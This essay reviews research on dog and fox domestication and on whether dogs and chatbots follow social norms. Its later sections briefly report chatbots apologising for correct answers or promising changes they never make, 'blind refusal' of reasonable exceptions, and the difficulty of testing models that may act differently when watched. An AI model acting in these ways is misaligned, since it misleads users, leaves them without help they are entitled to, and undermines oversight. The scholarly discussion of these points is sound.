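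To test whether the difference was genetic, the team bred a second line for aggression towards people and moved embryos between the two lines. In each operation, Trut took a tame female and an aggressive one, both about a week pregnant, and replaced some of one female's embryos with embryos from the other. The litter then contained both the mother's own pups and foster pups, which the team could later tell apart by coat colour. In one litter with an aggressive mother, her own pups growled at people, while the tame foster pups ran to the cage door wagging their tails as soon as they could walk. The mother growled, took the foster pups by the neck and threw them back into the nest.

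Trut and a colleague recorded the behaviour themselves, and they would have known from the coats which pups came from which line. Using observers who didn't know this would have been stricter. But growling is hard to mistake for tail-wagging, and the pups had shared a womb and a nest, so the case for inheritance is strong.

Trut also reports that the elite pups opened their eyes a day earlier than is typical for foxes and responded to sounds two days earlier. If this let the pups notice people sooner, they may have had longer to get used to them. That would fit the idea that domestication widened the period in which a young animal accepts people.

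In 1974 Trut moved into a small house with a pregnant elite fox called Pushinka. After a difficult first week, Pushinka lay at Trut's feet while she worked, and after giving birth she carried one of her pups to Trut. One night in July, Pushinka ran at a night guard and barked like a guard dog. Trut took this as proof of doglike loyalty, but it was one incident with one fox, and Pushinka may just have been startled.

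The result most relevant to dogs' skills came in 2005, when Brian Hare and colleagues gave gesture tests to fox kits from the tame line, kits from a control line not bred for tameness, and dog puppies. Nobody had previously tested either fox line on gestures or bred it for skill with them. The tame kits used human gestures as well as the puppies did and better than the control kits.

The tameness account predicts this result, which is the best evidence that skill with human signals can appear without selection for it. The result doesn't show that the tame kits understood gestures any better, because a kit that is nervous of the experimenter will do badly whatever it understands. The tameness account requires only that breeding removed this nervousness.

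The fox experiment shows that selection for tameness can produce doglike behaviour, but it doesn't show that this happened in wolves. The founding foxes weren't wild. *Human Social Evolution* points out that people had bred the foxes' ancestors in captivity for about 50 years. Few wolves around an ice age camp can have faced selection as strict as Belyaev's.

Dugatkin also uses the word "tameness" both for the calmest foxes and for those that were most sociable towards people. In the early years, the best foxes were the ones that stayed calm. Once some foxes were running up to be petted, the team added a higher category for them, and it bred from the highest scorers. Later generations were therefore selected for friendliness as well as for lack of fear. The foxes are strong evidence that skill need not have been the target of selection, but they can't separate the tameness account from the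 sociability account. They also leave deference open, because nobody tested whether a fox would let a person take the lead.

### Wolves work together better than dogs do

If domestication made dogs more tolerant and cooperative in general, they should also cooperate well with one another. In 2017, Sarah Marshall-Pescini and colleagues tested this with similarly raised wolves and dogs at the Wolf Science Center, using a task first tried with chimpanzees. A tray of food lies out of reach behind a fence, with a rope threaded through it so that both ends stick out. If two animals pull the ends at the same time, the tray slides towards them, but if only one pulls, the rope comes loose and neither gets the food.

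Overall, the wolves succeeded in about 100 of 416 attempts and the dogs in 2 of 472. *A task-experienced partner does not help dogs be as successful as wolves* (Marshall-Pescini, Basin and Range, 2018) gives the results by pair. Without training, five of seven wolf pairs solved the task at least once, and the best pair succeeded in 56% of trials. Only one of eight dog pairs solved it, and only once. After training, three of four wolf pairs succeeded in between 14% and 92% of trials, while one of six dog pairs succeeded once.

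The dogs seemed to fail because they avoided each other. Usually one dog worked at the ropes while the other stood by or wandered off, so they rarely had a chance to discover that both had to pull. Wolves went to the tray even when their partner was already busy with it.

In the follow-up study, each animal worked with a dominant partner that already knew the task. Two of the three expert dogs had learned to wait 30 seconds for a partner, longer than the wolves had ever had to wait. Having an expert partner raised the average success rate from 0.3% to 19% in dog pairs and from 11% to 63% in wolf pairs. One dog pair later solved two trays in a row in 77% of trials.

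With an expert present, both dogs were at the tray together as often as both wolves were, yet the dogs still succeeded much less often, so keeping out of each other's way can't be the whole explanation. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues suggest that wolves may also understand better how the rope, the tray and the partner fit together. Dogs did better with a partner far from them in rank, while wolves did better with one close in rank. These comparisons rest on six dog pairs and five wolf pairs, so the effect of rank could easily be due to which animals happened to be in them.

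Feeding tests support the same conclusion. Wynne describes experiments in which packs of dogs and packs of wolves, raised in similar ways, were given a carcass. The lower-ranking wolves ate about as much as the dominant ones, whereas the dominant dogs kept the carcass to themselves. When pairs of dogs got a piece of food large enough to share, the subordinate often did not dare approach it. In an older study of poodles and wolves raised in mixed groups, the male poodles outranked the wolves in access to food at four months.

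Wolves have also learned better than dogs from their own kind. *Wolves Are Better Imitators of Conspecifics than Dogs* reports that six-month-old wolves readily opened a box after watching a member of their own species demonstrate, while dogs of the same age failed to. *Wolves, but not dogs, are prosocial in a touch screen task* found that wolves were more generous than similarly raised dogs towards partners of their own species.

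Wynne attributes this to the different ways dogs and wolves get food. Wolves must cooperate to bring down large prey, and a successful hunt leaves more meat than one wolf can eat. A dog scavenging on a rubbish heap needs no help, and every other dog there is a competitor. In an earlier study, trained pet dogs from shared households did succeed at pulling ropes together, but their owner was present, and life in a human home may have taught them to tolerate each other.

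This evidence makes it very hard to defend the extended tameness account, which holds that dogs are more tolerant of everyone than wolves are. It doesn't refute the original version, which concerned only fear of people and aggression towards them.

### The same task with a person

Range, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues then replaced the second animal with a person. They tested 15 wolves and 12 dogs from the same centre, each with the trainer it got on with best. The trainer was not allowed to speak to, look at or gesture to the animal. In half the trials, the animal reached the tray about three seconds before the trainer and could choose either end of the rope. In the other half, the trainer arrived first and took one end, so the animal had to use the other.

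The wolves succeeded in 61.5% of trials and the dogs in 49%. Once the researchers allowed for practice and earlier success, species made almost no difference. Both species did worse when the person had arrived first, probably because she was often holding the end they preferred.

The wolves and dogs dealt with that differently. Fourteen of the 15 wolves tried at least once to take the person's rope end, and on average a wolf tried about seven times. Only two of the 12 dogs tried, seven times between them. But the dogs were no better than the wolves at going round to the free end, so they hadn't found a smarter solution.

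Animals that had mastered one tray moved on to a test with two, placed 10 metres apart. Wolves solved both trays in 76% of trials and dogs in 67%, again not a reliable difference. After the first tray, the person waited five seconds to see whether the animal would set off for the second. Wolves went first in 60% of trials and dogs in 35%. When the person went first, dogs followed her closely 70% of the time and wolves 42%.

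Range and colleagues conclude that dogs inherited the ability to cooperate from wolves and that selection then made them more compliant partners. The equal success rates are evidence against the view that dogs were selected for skill. They also fit the results of an earlier experiment in *Social learning from humans or conspecifics*, where Range and Virányi (2013) tested 11 wolves and 14 dogs aged four to seven months. A person or a familiar dog carried a dead chick to one of three spots in a meadow and left it there. Both species found the chick more often after watching than when nobody had shown them where it was. Both also noticed when the person had only pretended to hide it, and searched that spot less.

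After a demonstrator dog walked out without a chick, the dogs searched less but the wolves did not. The demonstrator dogs disliked chicks, and Range and Virányi suspect that the wolves noticed this and lost interest even when there was a chick to find. I would be wary of relying much on this explanation, but the main finding, that wolves raised among people learned from them, is clear enough.

The evidence for deference is weaker. The difference in who led was statistically solid, but the difference in following only just passed the usual threshold for significance. On the way to the first tray, where the person also set off ahead, wolves followed her in 62% of trials and dogs in 60%. If dogs were generally readier to follow people, they should have followed her more often than wolves did there too. Persistence could explain some of the remaining differences. A wolf that knows there is food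 on the second tray may go and get it, and a wolf that wants a particular rope end may keep trying for it. Range and colleagues proposed the deference hypothesis after seeing these results, so it still needs a test designed to prove it wrong.

Range, Kassis and colleagues also tested whether the dogs waited for the person because they understood the task less well than the wolves. In a second study, *Wolves and dogs recruit human partners in the cooperative string-pulling task* (2019), they released the person ten seconds after the animal. Nine wolves and eight dogs waited for her in 88% of trials, with no difference between the species. In another test, the animals could let the person in by stepping on a marker, and they did so more often when the tray needed two to pull it. The dogs seem to have known when they needed help about as well as the wolves did.

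### Do dogs want company more?

Range and colleagues argue that greater sociability can't explain their results, because it would have made the dogs more successful than the wolves. That doesn't follow, because an animal can love being near people without being any better at pulling a rope with them. A test of the sociability account should measure how much an animal wants contact with people.

Lazzaroni and colleagues tested 16 wolves and 13 dogs from the Wolf Science Center. One familiar person dropped five pieces of dry food in front of the animal over 30 seconds without making eye contact. Another crouched, spoke kindly and offered to stroke it, also for 30 seconds. Both people then stood still, two metres apart, and the animal could approach either or neither. Each animal did the test twice, with the two people swapping roles.

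The dogs stayed longer than the wolves with the person who stroked them, and were more likely to approach someone at the end. Both species had been raised the same way, so the difference is probably inherited. But neither showed a clear preference for the person who had stroked them over the one who had fed them, so the results don't show whether dogs approach people out of affection, in the hope of food or from habit.

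Lazzaroni and colleagues also tested 46 free-ranging dogs in a Moroccan town, which lived mainly on rubbish, and 53 pet dogs in Viennese dog parks. The free-ranging dogs spent longer being stroked, although the pets should have wanted more contact if experience of people creates the desire for it. The researchers suspected that the parks were distracting, so they tested 31 more pets in a familiar private garden, and these stayed about as long as the free-ranging dogs. Seven street dogs that seemed uncomfortable with people did not take part, which probably made the free-ranging group look friendlier than it was. Even so, dogs evidently don't need to live in a human home to enjoy human company.

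In 2015, Miho Nagasawa and colleagues looked for a biological basis for the bond between dogs and their owners. They measured oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding between mothers and infants, in the urine of dogs and owners before and after half an hour together. When the dog gazed at its owner for a long time, oxytocin rose in both. Hand-raised wolves rarely looked their human partners in the eye, and the researchers found no such effect with them. When the researchers sprayed oxytocin into dogs' noses, female dogs gazed at their owners for longer, and the owners' oxytocin rose too. Male dogs did not respond this way.

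Nagasawa and colleagues concluded that dogs had come to bond with people through the hormonal loop that bonds human parents and babies. The evidence for an evolutionary change is weaker than the evidence for the loop. The dogs were pets living with their owners and the wolves were not, so upbringing could explain part of the difference. Wolves may also avoid eye contact because a stare can be a threat. A rise in the hormone during affectionate contact would fit selection for tameness about as well as selection for sociability.

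The genetic study, by Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues in 2017, started from Williams-Beuren syndrome. People with this rare condition lack a short stretch of one chromosome, and many of them are strikingly friendly, even to strangers. In the matching region of the canine genome, the researchers found that structural changes in several genes were associated with more sociable behaviour.

The study had fewer than 30 animals from two species, which is a problem because dogs and wolves differ in many genes and many behaviours. A variant that most dogs carry and most wolves lack will tend to correlate with anything dogs do more. The behavioural measure was also open to question because, as Lazzaroni and colleagues note, the animals met a person and a puzzle box at the same time. The pet dogs spent longer with the person, but the wolves may just have been busy with the box. The result makes these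 genes worth studying further, but it doesn't establish that they made dogs friendly.

### What is still in contention

The skill account has the least support of the three. Foxes became good at following gestures without being selected for it, and hand-raised wolves succeed with human partners as often as dogs do. Later breeders may have improved such skills in dogs they wanted for particular jobs, but there is little reason to think that selection for skill produced the first dogs.

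Some selection against fear almost certainly took place. Range and colleagues accept it as the first step in domestication, and it would explain why dogs need so much less early contact with people than wolves do. We can't conclude from hand-raised wolves that fear was unimportant, because their upbringing has already removed most of it. Range and Virányi concede that intensive socialisation may give wolves what domestication gave dogs. The evidence therefore supports the canine cooperation hypothesis well as a claim about what wolves can do, but less well as an account of how dogs came to do the same.

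Dogs may also have become more sociable or more deferential, and the same dog could easily be both. Wynne explains deference differently. Dogs live in steeper hierarchies than wolves, some human postures resemble the signals dogs use for rank, and people control nearly everything a dog needs. Dogs may therefore treat people as "super-dominant", higher in rank than any dog could be. If so, they give way to a person as they would to a very powerful dog, and selection need not have made them deferential to people in particular. Range and colleagues, by contrast, think their dogs worked well with trainers because a lifetime of kind treatment had taught the dogs to expect no conflict over the food. Varying how much control a person has over a dog's food might help to decide between these views.

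Most comparisons of dogs and wolves raised the same way come from the Wolf Science Center, and many of the animals took part in several of them. The dogs there are mongrels, many from Hungarian shelters. Studies at a second centre with different dogs and wolves could produce different results. *Cooperation and cognition in wild canids* (2022) describes the field as heavily understudied and notes that most studies used captive animals.

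In the rope experiments, dogs that almost never managed to pull together with another dog did so about half the time with a person. This is partly because a trainer is an easy partner who follows fixed rules and doesn't fight for the food. Three wolves new to the task also did better with a person than most untrained pairs of wolves did together, succeeding in 36%, 53% and 92% of trials. Wolves did far better than dogs when working with their own kind, and the two species did equally well with people. Dogs' success with people is therefore no evidence that they are more cooperative in general, or that they understand others better than wolves do. Some of that success may come from leaving the rope alone when a person is holding it.

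## When does behaviour that fits a norm count as following it?

A dog that leaves a rope alone while a person holds it may be respecting her claim to it, or may only want to avoid trouble. The behaviour looks the same either way. Philosophers have long distinguished doing what a rule requires from doing it because of the rule, and the distinction applies to dogs and machines as well as to people.

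Suppose a family does not allow its dog on the sofa, and the dog stays off. The dog conforms to the norm because it does what the norm requires, whatever its reason. It follows the norm if it stays off because it treats the norm as a standard for its own conduct. It is bound by the norm if it is answerable to others for staying off, so that they may scold or punish it for getting on the sofa.

A dog that stays off the sofa only because its hips are too bad for jumping conforms perfectly to the rule against getting on it, but isn't following the rule. The same is true of the family's tortoise, which isn't bound by the rule either, because nobody would blame it for being on the sofa. A widow who lives alone and keeps her shoes off the sofa because she thinks that is how one treats furniture is following a norm, although she answers to nobody for it.

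A norm can also bind people who neither keep it nor know about it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, retell the story of Briggs, an anthropologist who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada. She misunderstood their repeated warnings against showing emotion in public, so her hosts applied stronger and stronger sanctions.

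Following a norm requires, by definition, conforming to it, but people can try to follow one and fail. For example, a guest who knows she should keep off the good sofa may sit on it because she thinks the other sofa is the good one.

Most pet dogs are harder to classify. They conform to the rule while the family is around, and the family scolds them when they don't, so the rule binds them in at least a minimal sense. Whether they count as following it depends on why they conform.

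### Duty, training and rules

Immanuel Kant made a similar distinction in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). His example is a shopkeeper who charges an inexperienced customer the same price as everyone else. The shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty, but he may do so only because a reputation for honesty brings in trade. For Kant, he acts from duty, and his act has moral worth, only if he charges the fair price because it is right.

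An observer can't tell from a single sale which kind of shopkeeper this is. A sale to a customer who will never come back or find out whether the price was fair would reveal more. Kant was writing about moral duties, which he thought rational beings impose on themselves, and he would not have counted a house rule about furniture as one. Following a norm, as defined here, requires much less than acting from duty, but in both cases the reason for an act matters as well as the act.

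The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described pattern-governed behaviour, which falls between merely conforming to a rule and obeying it. To obey a rule, in his sense, one has to grasp it and mean to act on it. It is hard to see how a child could learn a first language this way, because the child would already need a language to understand its rules. Pattern-governed behaviour was Sellars's solution. Waggish's blog post *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes his definition from a 1974 essay, which says that such behaviour shows a pattern because reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to produce it and weakened the tendency to do otherwise. The learner need not intend the pattern.

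The sofa dog fits this description well. Someone scolds it when it jumps on the sofa and gives it a biscuit when it lies on the rug, and after some weeks it stays on the rug. The lame dog's behaviour matched the rule by accident, but this dog's matches because the family had the rule in mind when they trained it, even though the dog may have no concept of a rule.

Sellars also separated rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. A clock ought to strike on the hour, but only its maker or owner can act on that. "The dog ought to be off the sofa" may work the same way, in that the family judges the dog by it but the trainer has to act on it. Sellars kept pattern-governed behaviour distinct from obeying rules, though he thought obeying rules grows out of such behaviour. Waggish therefore stretches the word "following" in taking Sellars to show that following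 a rule needs no intention.

Ludwig Wittgenstein also started with training. In notes from the 1930s, he imagines a builder who calls out "brick" or "slab" and an assistant who brings the right stone. Children learn this language by being trained, and he says he means "trained" in the same sense as when people talk about training animals. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he adds that training explains how a person came to react to a signpost in a certain way, but that the reaction counts as going by the signpost only if there is also an established custom of using signposts. He also argues that thinking one is following a rule must differ from following it, because otherwise nobody could get it wrong.

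On these views, learning behaviour through rewards doesn't settle whether a dog or a language model follows rules, because people start by learning that way too. Writers who apply Wittgenstein to language models disagree about how close the models come to following rules. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that human readers take a model's output as moves within the rules of a conversation, although the model follows no rules. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the philosopher Gubelmann's opposing view that training on human feedback brings models into some norm-governed practices, but holds that people use models within such practices and the models don't take part. It adds that rewarding or punishing a model for its use of language would be meaningless. That claim is hard to reconcile with post-training, in which rewards for preferred replies change what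 the model later says. In Sellars's terms, such a model shows at least pattern-governed behaviour.

### Norms from mutual correction

None of this explains where norms come from. Haugeland (1982), in *Heidegger on Being a Person*, offers an account that doesn't presuppose language or reason. He imagines creatures that are conformists by nature. By this he means that they imitate one another and are also censorious, in that they try to make their neighbours act the same way and suppress behaviour that differs.

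When creatures imitate their neighbours and punish unusual behaviour, their habits form clusters. Chance and circumstance decide how many clusters form and where. Haugeland calls these clusters norms because of the punishment. Imitation alone would make some behaviour common and the rest unusual, but punishment makes the unusual behaviour improper. He contrasts norms with conventions as the philosopher David Lewis defined them, where each person goes along with an established pattern because it is in their interest. A norm in Haugeland's sense need not benefit anyone.

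Correction also needs a target. Haugeland imagines a community whose members are whole beehives. When one bee visits a forbidden flower, a neighbouring hive stings that bee's sisters. If stinging any bee makes the entire hive stop what it was doing, the hive is what he calls a unit of accountability, meaning the thing that is punished and changes its behaviour. Parents similarly punish a child for what its fingers stole, but tools are never accountable, however badly they work.

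By this standard, the sofa dog counts as following the norm, because the family scolds the whole dog and the dog changes its behaviour. With a chatbot, it is less clear which unit takes the punishment and learns. A user who objects to an insult may get a politer reply, but unless the system stores the complaint, its behaviour in other conversations will change only if the developer retrains it. The unit may be the company and its model together.

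The dog still lacks the habit of censuring failures to conform, which is half of what makes a conformist. In Haugeland's community, every creature with a habit of doing something in certain circumstances also has a habit of censuring failures to do it. The two habits are separate, so a creature can censure its own failures. Haugeland thinks full human responsibility also requires people to notice when their roles conflict and to settle the conflict, as a priest in love might by leaving the priesthood.

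Starting from Haugeland's later work, Crowell argues in *Commitment* that nothing truly binds us unless we can bind ourselves. On that view, a scolded dog is under pressure but isn't bound. This report uses a weaker, social definition, which has the advantage that anyone can check whether a community holds a member to account.

Some researchers on animal behaviour require less for norm-following than Haugeland does. Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, summarise the psychologist Heyes's account, in which people act in ways that win approval (compliance), react well or badly to what others do (enforcement), and talk about what is appropriate (commentary). Heyes replies in *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* that compliance and enforcement are enough for an implicit kind of normativity. Monkeys would have this kind if they adopted a group's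 food preferences because its members rewarded them for it. The sofa dog arguably would too, if the family counts as its group. Part of the dispute over whether animals have norms is therefore about how broadly to define "norm".

### The argument that chatbots are not bound

In 2023 the philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, published *AI Chatbots Don’t Care About Your Social Norms*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

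1. People sanction those who break norms, sometimes openly and sometimes by avoiding them. This is what separates norms from mere conventions.

2. Sanctions have force because people care about their standing. Someone with a bad reputation can lose friends and work, and upbringing adds feelings such as shame.

3. People are bound by norms because others can hold them to account and because it matters to them.

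4. Chatbots predict how a conversation will go. They have no reputation to defend and gain nothing by being honest.

5. Chatbots therefore conform to human norms, loosely, without being bound by them.

The essay also describes how a small change of prompt could make the chatbots of its day produce conspiracy theories or racist tirades, and how they might apologise for a correct answer if a user called it wrong. These descriptions are out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on them. How often a chatbot offends people measures how well it conforms to norms. If the premises are true, norms bind even a man who is rude every day, but they would not bind a chatbot that never offended anyone.

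The third premise is the weakest because it ties being answerable to caring about one's standing. A swindler who feels no shame and doesn't care what anyone thinks of him still has to answer for fraud. Caring about one's standing explains why sanctions work on most people, but it doesn't make them answerable. It also isn't the same as following a norm. Browning and LeCun remark that even selfish people stay in line to avoid being shamed. Such people conform to the norm and are bound by it without treating it as a standard of their own.

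One objection to the fourth premise is that chatbots do face sanctions, since raters mark down their bad replies during training. Anagnou and Salge (*In Search of Machine Normativity*, 2026) accept that such training is a form of social enforcement, but an odd one. A dog that learns to sit for a treat already wants the treat, whereas the model has only the stake that its developer gives it. After release, the reward is gone, and the model is left with what they call an emulated stake, meaning that it acts as though pleasing people mattered to it.

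If that is right, people could influence chatbots through approval and disapproval even if Browning and LeCun are correct that chatbots don't care. A model would only need to change what it does when others object. The case for dogs is stronger, because a dog has food, comfort and company to lose, though hardly a reputation in the human sense.

### Can prediction be enough?

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, offer a theory of norms in which caring is not necessary. They define conventions as patterns of behaviour that people reproduce mainly because others have done so before, and sanctions as words or acts that convey approval or disapproval. A behaviour is normative when a society-wide convention encourages it, or discourages the alternative, through sanctions. One family's house rule is too local to be a norm in this sense, but the expectation that owners will stop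 their dogs biting strangers is widespread enough.

They model a person as something like a language model with a memory. This model chooses an action by predicting the answers to three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do in such a situation? Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If her memory also contains a friend's request to save the apple for him, or a rule against eating apples, she will most likely eat the banana instead. The request affects only today's choice, while the rule also affects what she does with other apples.

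An actor is sensitive to a sanction if remembering it makes the act less likely:

probability of the act, given a memory of disapproval < probability of the act, given the same memory without the disapproval

Disapproval aimed at someone else can be enough, as when the actor hears gossip about another person's offence. The definition does not require shame, reward or a wish to be liked, so a system that only predicts could meet it. This counts against Browning and LeCun's quick inference from the fact that chatbots predict text to the conclusion that they are oblivious to social pressure.

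Leibo and colleagues' definition of normative behaviour doesn't distinguish following a norm from conforming to it. It classifies behaviour by what a society approves of, whatever the individual's reasons, so a dog too lame to chase a stranger behaves normatively. Leibo and colleagues say that they judge their theory by its usefulness and don't deny that incentives affect people. They also allow that anxiety about violating others' expectations may be what moves people to comply.

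Agüera y Arcas (2022) gives another defence of prediction in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* He argues that statistics amount to understanding in any testable sense. Nobody can say how "real" understanding would differ from "fake" understanding in practice, so he proposes dropping the idea of fake understanding. His main example is conversation. To avoid contradictions that a listener may notice, a speaker has to model the listener, including the listener's model of the speaker.

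Agüera y Arcas's evidence comes from conversations with LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. In one, Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer and Bob secretly moves them. LaMDA correctly answered that Alice would look in the drawer. He calls such exchanges anecdotal, and much stronger models have since replaced LaMDA, but the argument doesn't depend on one system.

If Agüera y Arcas is right, a model can understand what a norm requires and how people will react to a breach. That contradicts the claim that chatbots don't recognise norms, but not the claim that they don't care about them. A confidence trickster, for example, understands honesty very well without caring about it. Agüera y Arcas says it is much less clear how to test for real feelings than for understanding. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar similarly distinguishes knowing which reasons favour an act from being disposed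 to act on them. A person or a model may have either without the other.

### What pointless rules reveal

It is hard to tell why people follow a useful rule. Drivers may keep to a speed limit because it is the law or because they don't want to crash. When a rule has no practical use, that second kind of reason doesn't apply. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue that such rules also show people whether their group still enforces its norms.

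They call a rule "silly" if keeping it gives nobody else a direct material benefit, however much it means to the group. Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. The men smoke the feathers, use only dark ones, and keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him, which shows that these are rules and not just habits.

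The paper tests the idea with simulated groups of 100. In each meeting, one member is a possible victim, another is a bystander, and an outsider decides whether to break a rule. The outsider complies only if the bystander is someone who punishes. The victim gains 1 point if the outsider follows an important rule and loses 1 if the outsider breaks it. Silly rules don't affect the victim's score. Punishers signal that they will act, which slightly lowers their score in each meeting. Members can leave for good and score zero afterwards, so they do better by staying only if more than half the group are punishers.

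Nobody knows the true share of punishers. Members estimate it from the people they have met:

estimated share = punishers met ÷ everyone met

Each member starts its count with some imaginary meetings. A confident member starts with 30 punishers and 20 others, and an unsure one with 1.2 and 0.8, so both estimate the share of punishers at 60%. After one meeting with a non-punisher, the confident member's estimate falls to 59%, but the unsure member's falls to 40%, and it now expects to do worse by staying than by leaving.

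Silly rules provide more interactions of this kind without putting anything important at risk. When 60% of members were punishers but members were unsure of this, about three quarters of groups survived the experiment if nine in ten of their interactions involved silly rules, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilising. When only 40% were punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which was better for their members. The advantage disappeared when signalling was too burdensome. It also disappeared when members were confident from the start, because silly rules were then a burden from which they learned little.

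A guest who sees a family send the dog off a worn-out sofa learns something about whether the family would step in if the dog snapped at her. This inference assumes that people who enforce trivial rules also enforce important ones. That is true in the simulation, where punishers enforce every rule, but a real family may be strict about the sofa and lax about biting. The outsiders in the simulation obey only when a punisher is present, so enforcement can keep behaviour in line even if those who obey don't treat the rules as standards.

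### Four tests

Whether someone is bound by a norm depends on how their community treats them, but following it should make some difference to their own behaviour. Four kinds of observation can help show whether they are following it, though each has other possible explanations.

The dog's behaviour in new cases shows what it has learned. If it has learned only that the brown sofa means trouble, it may climb onto a new white armchair. Staying off the armchair would be better evidence that it has learned the rule, but the dog might just find the armchair similar to the sofa. The most informative cases are those where the rule and the look of the furniture suggest different behaviour. For example, the family could give the old sofa to the dog and put a guest's mattress on the floor, where it looks like a dog bed. For models, Lazar puts great weight on whether judgements about different cases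 make sense together, because agents will meet situations that their training did not cover.

Another test is to leave the dog alone with the sofa and a hidden camera, which is like giving Kant's shopkeeper a customer who will never find out. Leibo and colleagues borrow a human example from the philosopher Peter Railton, in which Martha, staying overnight with a friend, sees the friend's diaries on a shelf and picks a dull book instead, although nobody would know. *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* describes how psychologists use the same comparison to detect social pressure. If people go along with a majority less often in private, the presence of others was part of the reason they did so in public. A dog that stays off the sofa when alone is harder to interpret, because it may be following the rule or may have a habit of sleeping by the front door. The observer also has to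 be sure that the animal or model doesn't know it is being watched, which is a serious difficulty in experiments on models.

Haugeland treats correcting behaviour, one's own or another's, as the mark of a conformist. A dog that got onto the sofa half asleep and climbed down before anyone came in would be correcting itself. One that drove a puppy off the cushions might be correcting the puppy, or might just want its place. Leibo and colleagues cite experiments in which two- and three-year-olds inferred a norm after seeing an action once and spontaneously objected when someone broke it. Words alone are weak evidence of correction. Anagnou and Salge warn that language models may apologise and promise to improve without changing what they do, so researchers should measure the models' actions. A good test would also include false accusations, because a model that apologises for everything isn't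 applying a standard.

The last test is to present a good reason for an exception. Suppose the floor is flooded and the sofa is the only dry place. Someone who understands what the rule is for will see that it can be broken. Lazar counts this as part of competence with norms, and he calls it "blind refusal" when a model won't help people get around a rule even if the rule is absurd or unjust. The test has to include bad excuses too, since accepting every excuse is no better than accepting none. Dogs are hard to test this way because nobody can explain a reason to them, and a dog that climbs up when its owner pats the cushion is only obeying a new signal. Models can discuss reasons, but Lazar notes that they easily produce a justification for any side.

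Someone who refuses to make an exception to a norm may still be following it. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World* argues that genuine rule-following requires resilience, which can look like blindness to reasons. Leibo and colleagues mention a bloody religious conflict over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three. The dissenters accepted persecution rather than change, and they certainly treated the rule as a standard for their own conduct.

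## Do dogs follow human rules, or respond to the person in front of them?

Researchers have used forbidden food to test whether dogs obey a rule when nobody is watching. They have also tested whether a ban still works when someone else is in the room, whether dogs behave differently after breaking a rule, and whether dogs copy people when they gain nothing from doing so.

### Forbidden food

In *Domestic dogs (Canis familiaris) are sensitive to the attentional state of humans*, Call, Bräuer and colleagues (2003) tested 12 dogs. An experimenter put a piece of dry food on the floor and forbade the dog to take it. Depending on the condition, she then watched the dog, closed her eyes, played a handheld computer game, turned her back or left the room. When she watched, the dogs took less food and approached it by a more roundabout route than in most of the other conditions.

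Schwab and Huber (2006), in *Obey or Not Obey?*, ran a similar test with 16 dogs and their owners in the dogs' own living rooms. The owner told the dog once to lie down, then for a minute watched it, read, watched television, sat with their back turned or stayed out of the room. In a third of the trials, the dog's favourite food lay 1.5 metres away. With food on the floor, the dogs got up more often when the owner had left than when the owner was watching. Without food, they got up sooner if the owner had left or turned away.

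How Schwab and Huber chose their dogs limits what the result can show about rules. They started with 41 dogs and kept only those that usually obeyed the command and took the food when left alone with it. They excluded thirteen dogs that did not take the food. Some of these may have been anxious or not hungry, but this requirement would also have excluded any dog that obeyed just as well when alone.

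In *Dogs steal in the dark*, Kaminski, Pitsch and Tomasello (2013) varied the lighting to test whether dogs react only to the sight of a watching face or take account of what the person can see. National Geographic (2013) reports that the 84 dogs were four times as likely to take forbidden food in a dark room as in a lit one. Light on the food made them more cautious, but light on the person made no difference. Kaminski and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the dogs were simply avoiding lit food. The dogs seem to have behaved as if what mattered was whether the person could see the food.

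A simpler explanation is that dogs rely on what they can see themselves. In *Domestic dogs conceal auditory but not visual information from others*, Bräuer, Keckeisen and colleagues put forbidden food in a tunnel, where a dog had to reach for it with a paw and couldn't see the experimenter. The dogs preferred to reach quietly, but they didn't try to stay out of her sight. A dog in a dark room can't see the food well either, so it may assume that nobody can.

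The evidence that dogs respond to a person's closed eyes is weaker than the evidence that they respond to the person leaving the room. In *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions* (2026), Bräuer, Bender and colleagues tested hunting dogs in Germany, Vanuatu, Mongolia, Madagascar and Peru, once with the owner's eyes open and once with them closed. Closing the eyes made no difference to whether the dogs took the forbidden food. The researchers suspect their procedure explains the result, because owners forbade the food less consistently than a trained experimenter would have.

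Dogs are sensitive to human attention even when no rule is involved. According to the review *Canine perspective-taking*, they also beg more from people who can see them. Udell, Dorey and Wynne found in *Can your dog read your mind?* that wolves also respond to human attention under some conditions, so domestication didn't create this sensitivity from nothing.

Dogs therefore notice whether a person is likely to catch them, but these experiments don't show how dogs regard the ban itself. A driver who speeds up after passing a camera still knows there is a limit and may even think it a good one. The important question is how much dogs still hold back when they are alone. To measure that, researchers would need to compare dogs left alone with forbidden food and dogs left alone with the same food when nobody had forbidden it.

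### When the person who set the rule leaves

Hertel, Kaminski and Tomasello (2014), in *Generalize or Personalize*, compared how dogs chose between two dishes of food with and without a ban on one of them, although a person was in the room during the ban. One dish was 1.2 metres from the gate where the dog waited, and the other was 3.5 metres away. At first, the 39 dogs could choose freely, and on average they took the nearer dish in 3.1 of four trials. Then an experimenter stood behind the nearer dish, said "This is mine!" in a firm voice and blocked any dog that came for it.

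In the trials that followed, she repeated the claim before the dog could choose. When she stayed in place, the dogs took the nearer dish in 1.3 of four trials on average. When she left for five seconds and came back, they took it in 1.9. When someone else came in and silently took her place, they took it in 2.3. Even a five-second absence weakened the ban, and a new person weakened it further.

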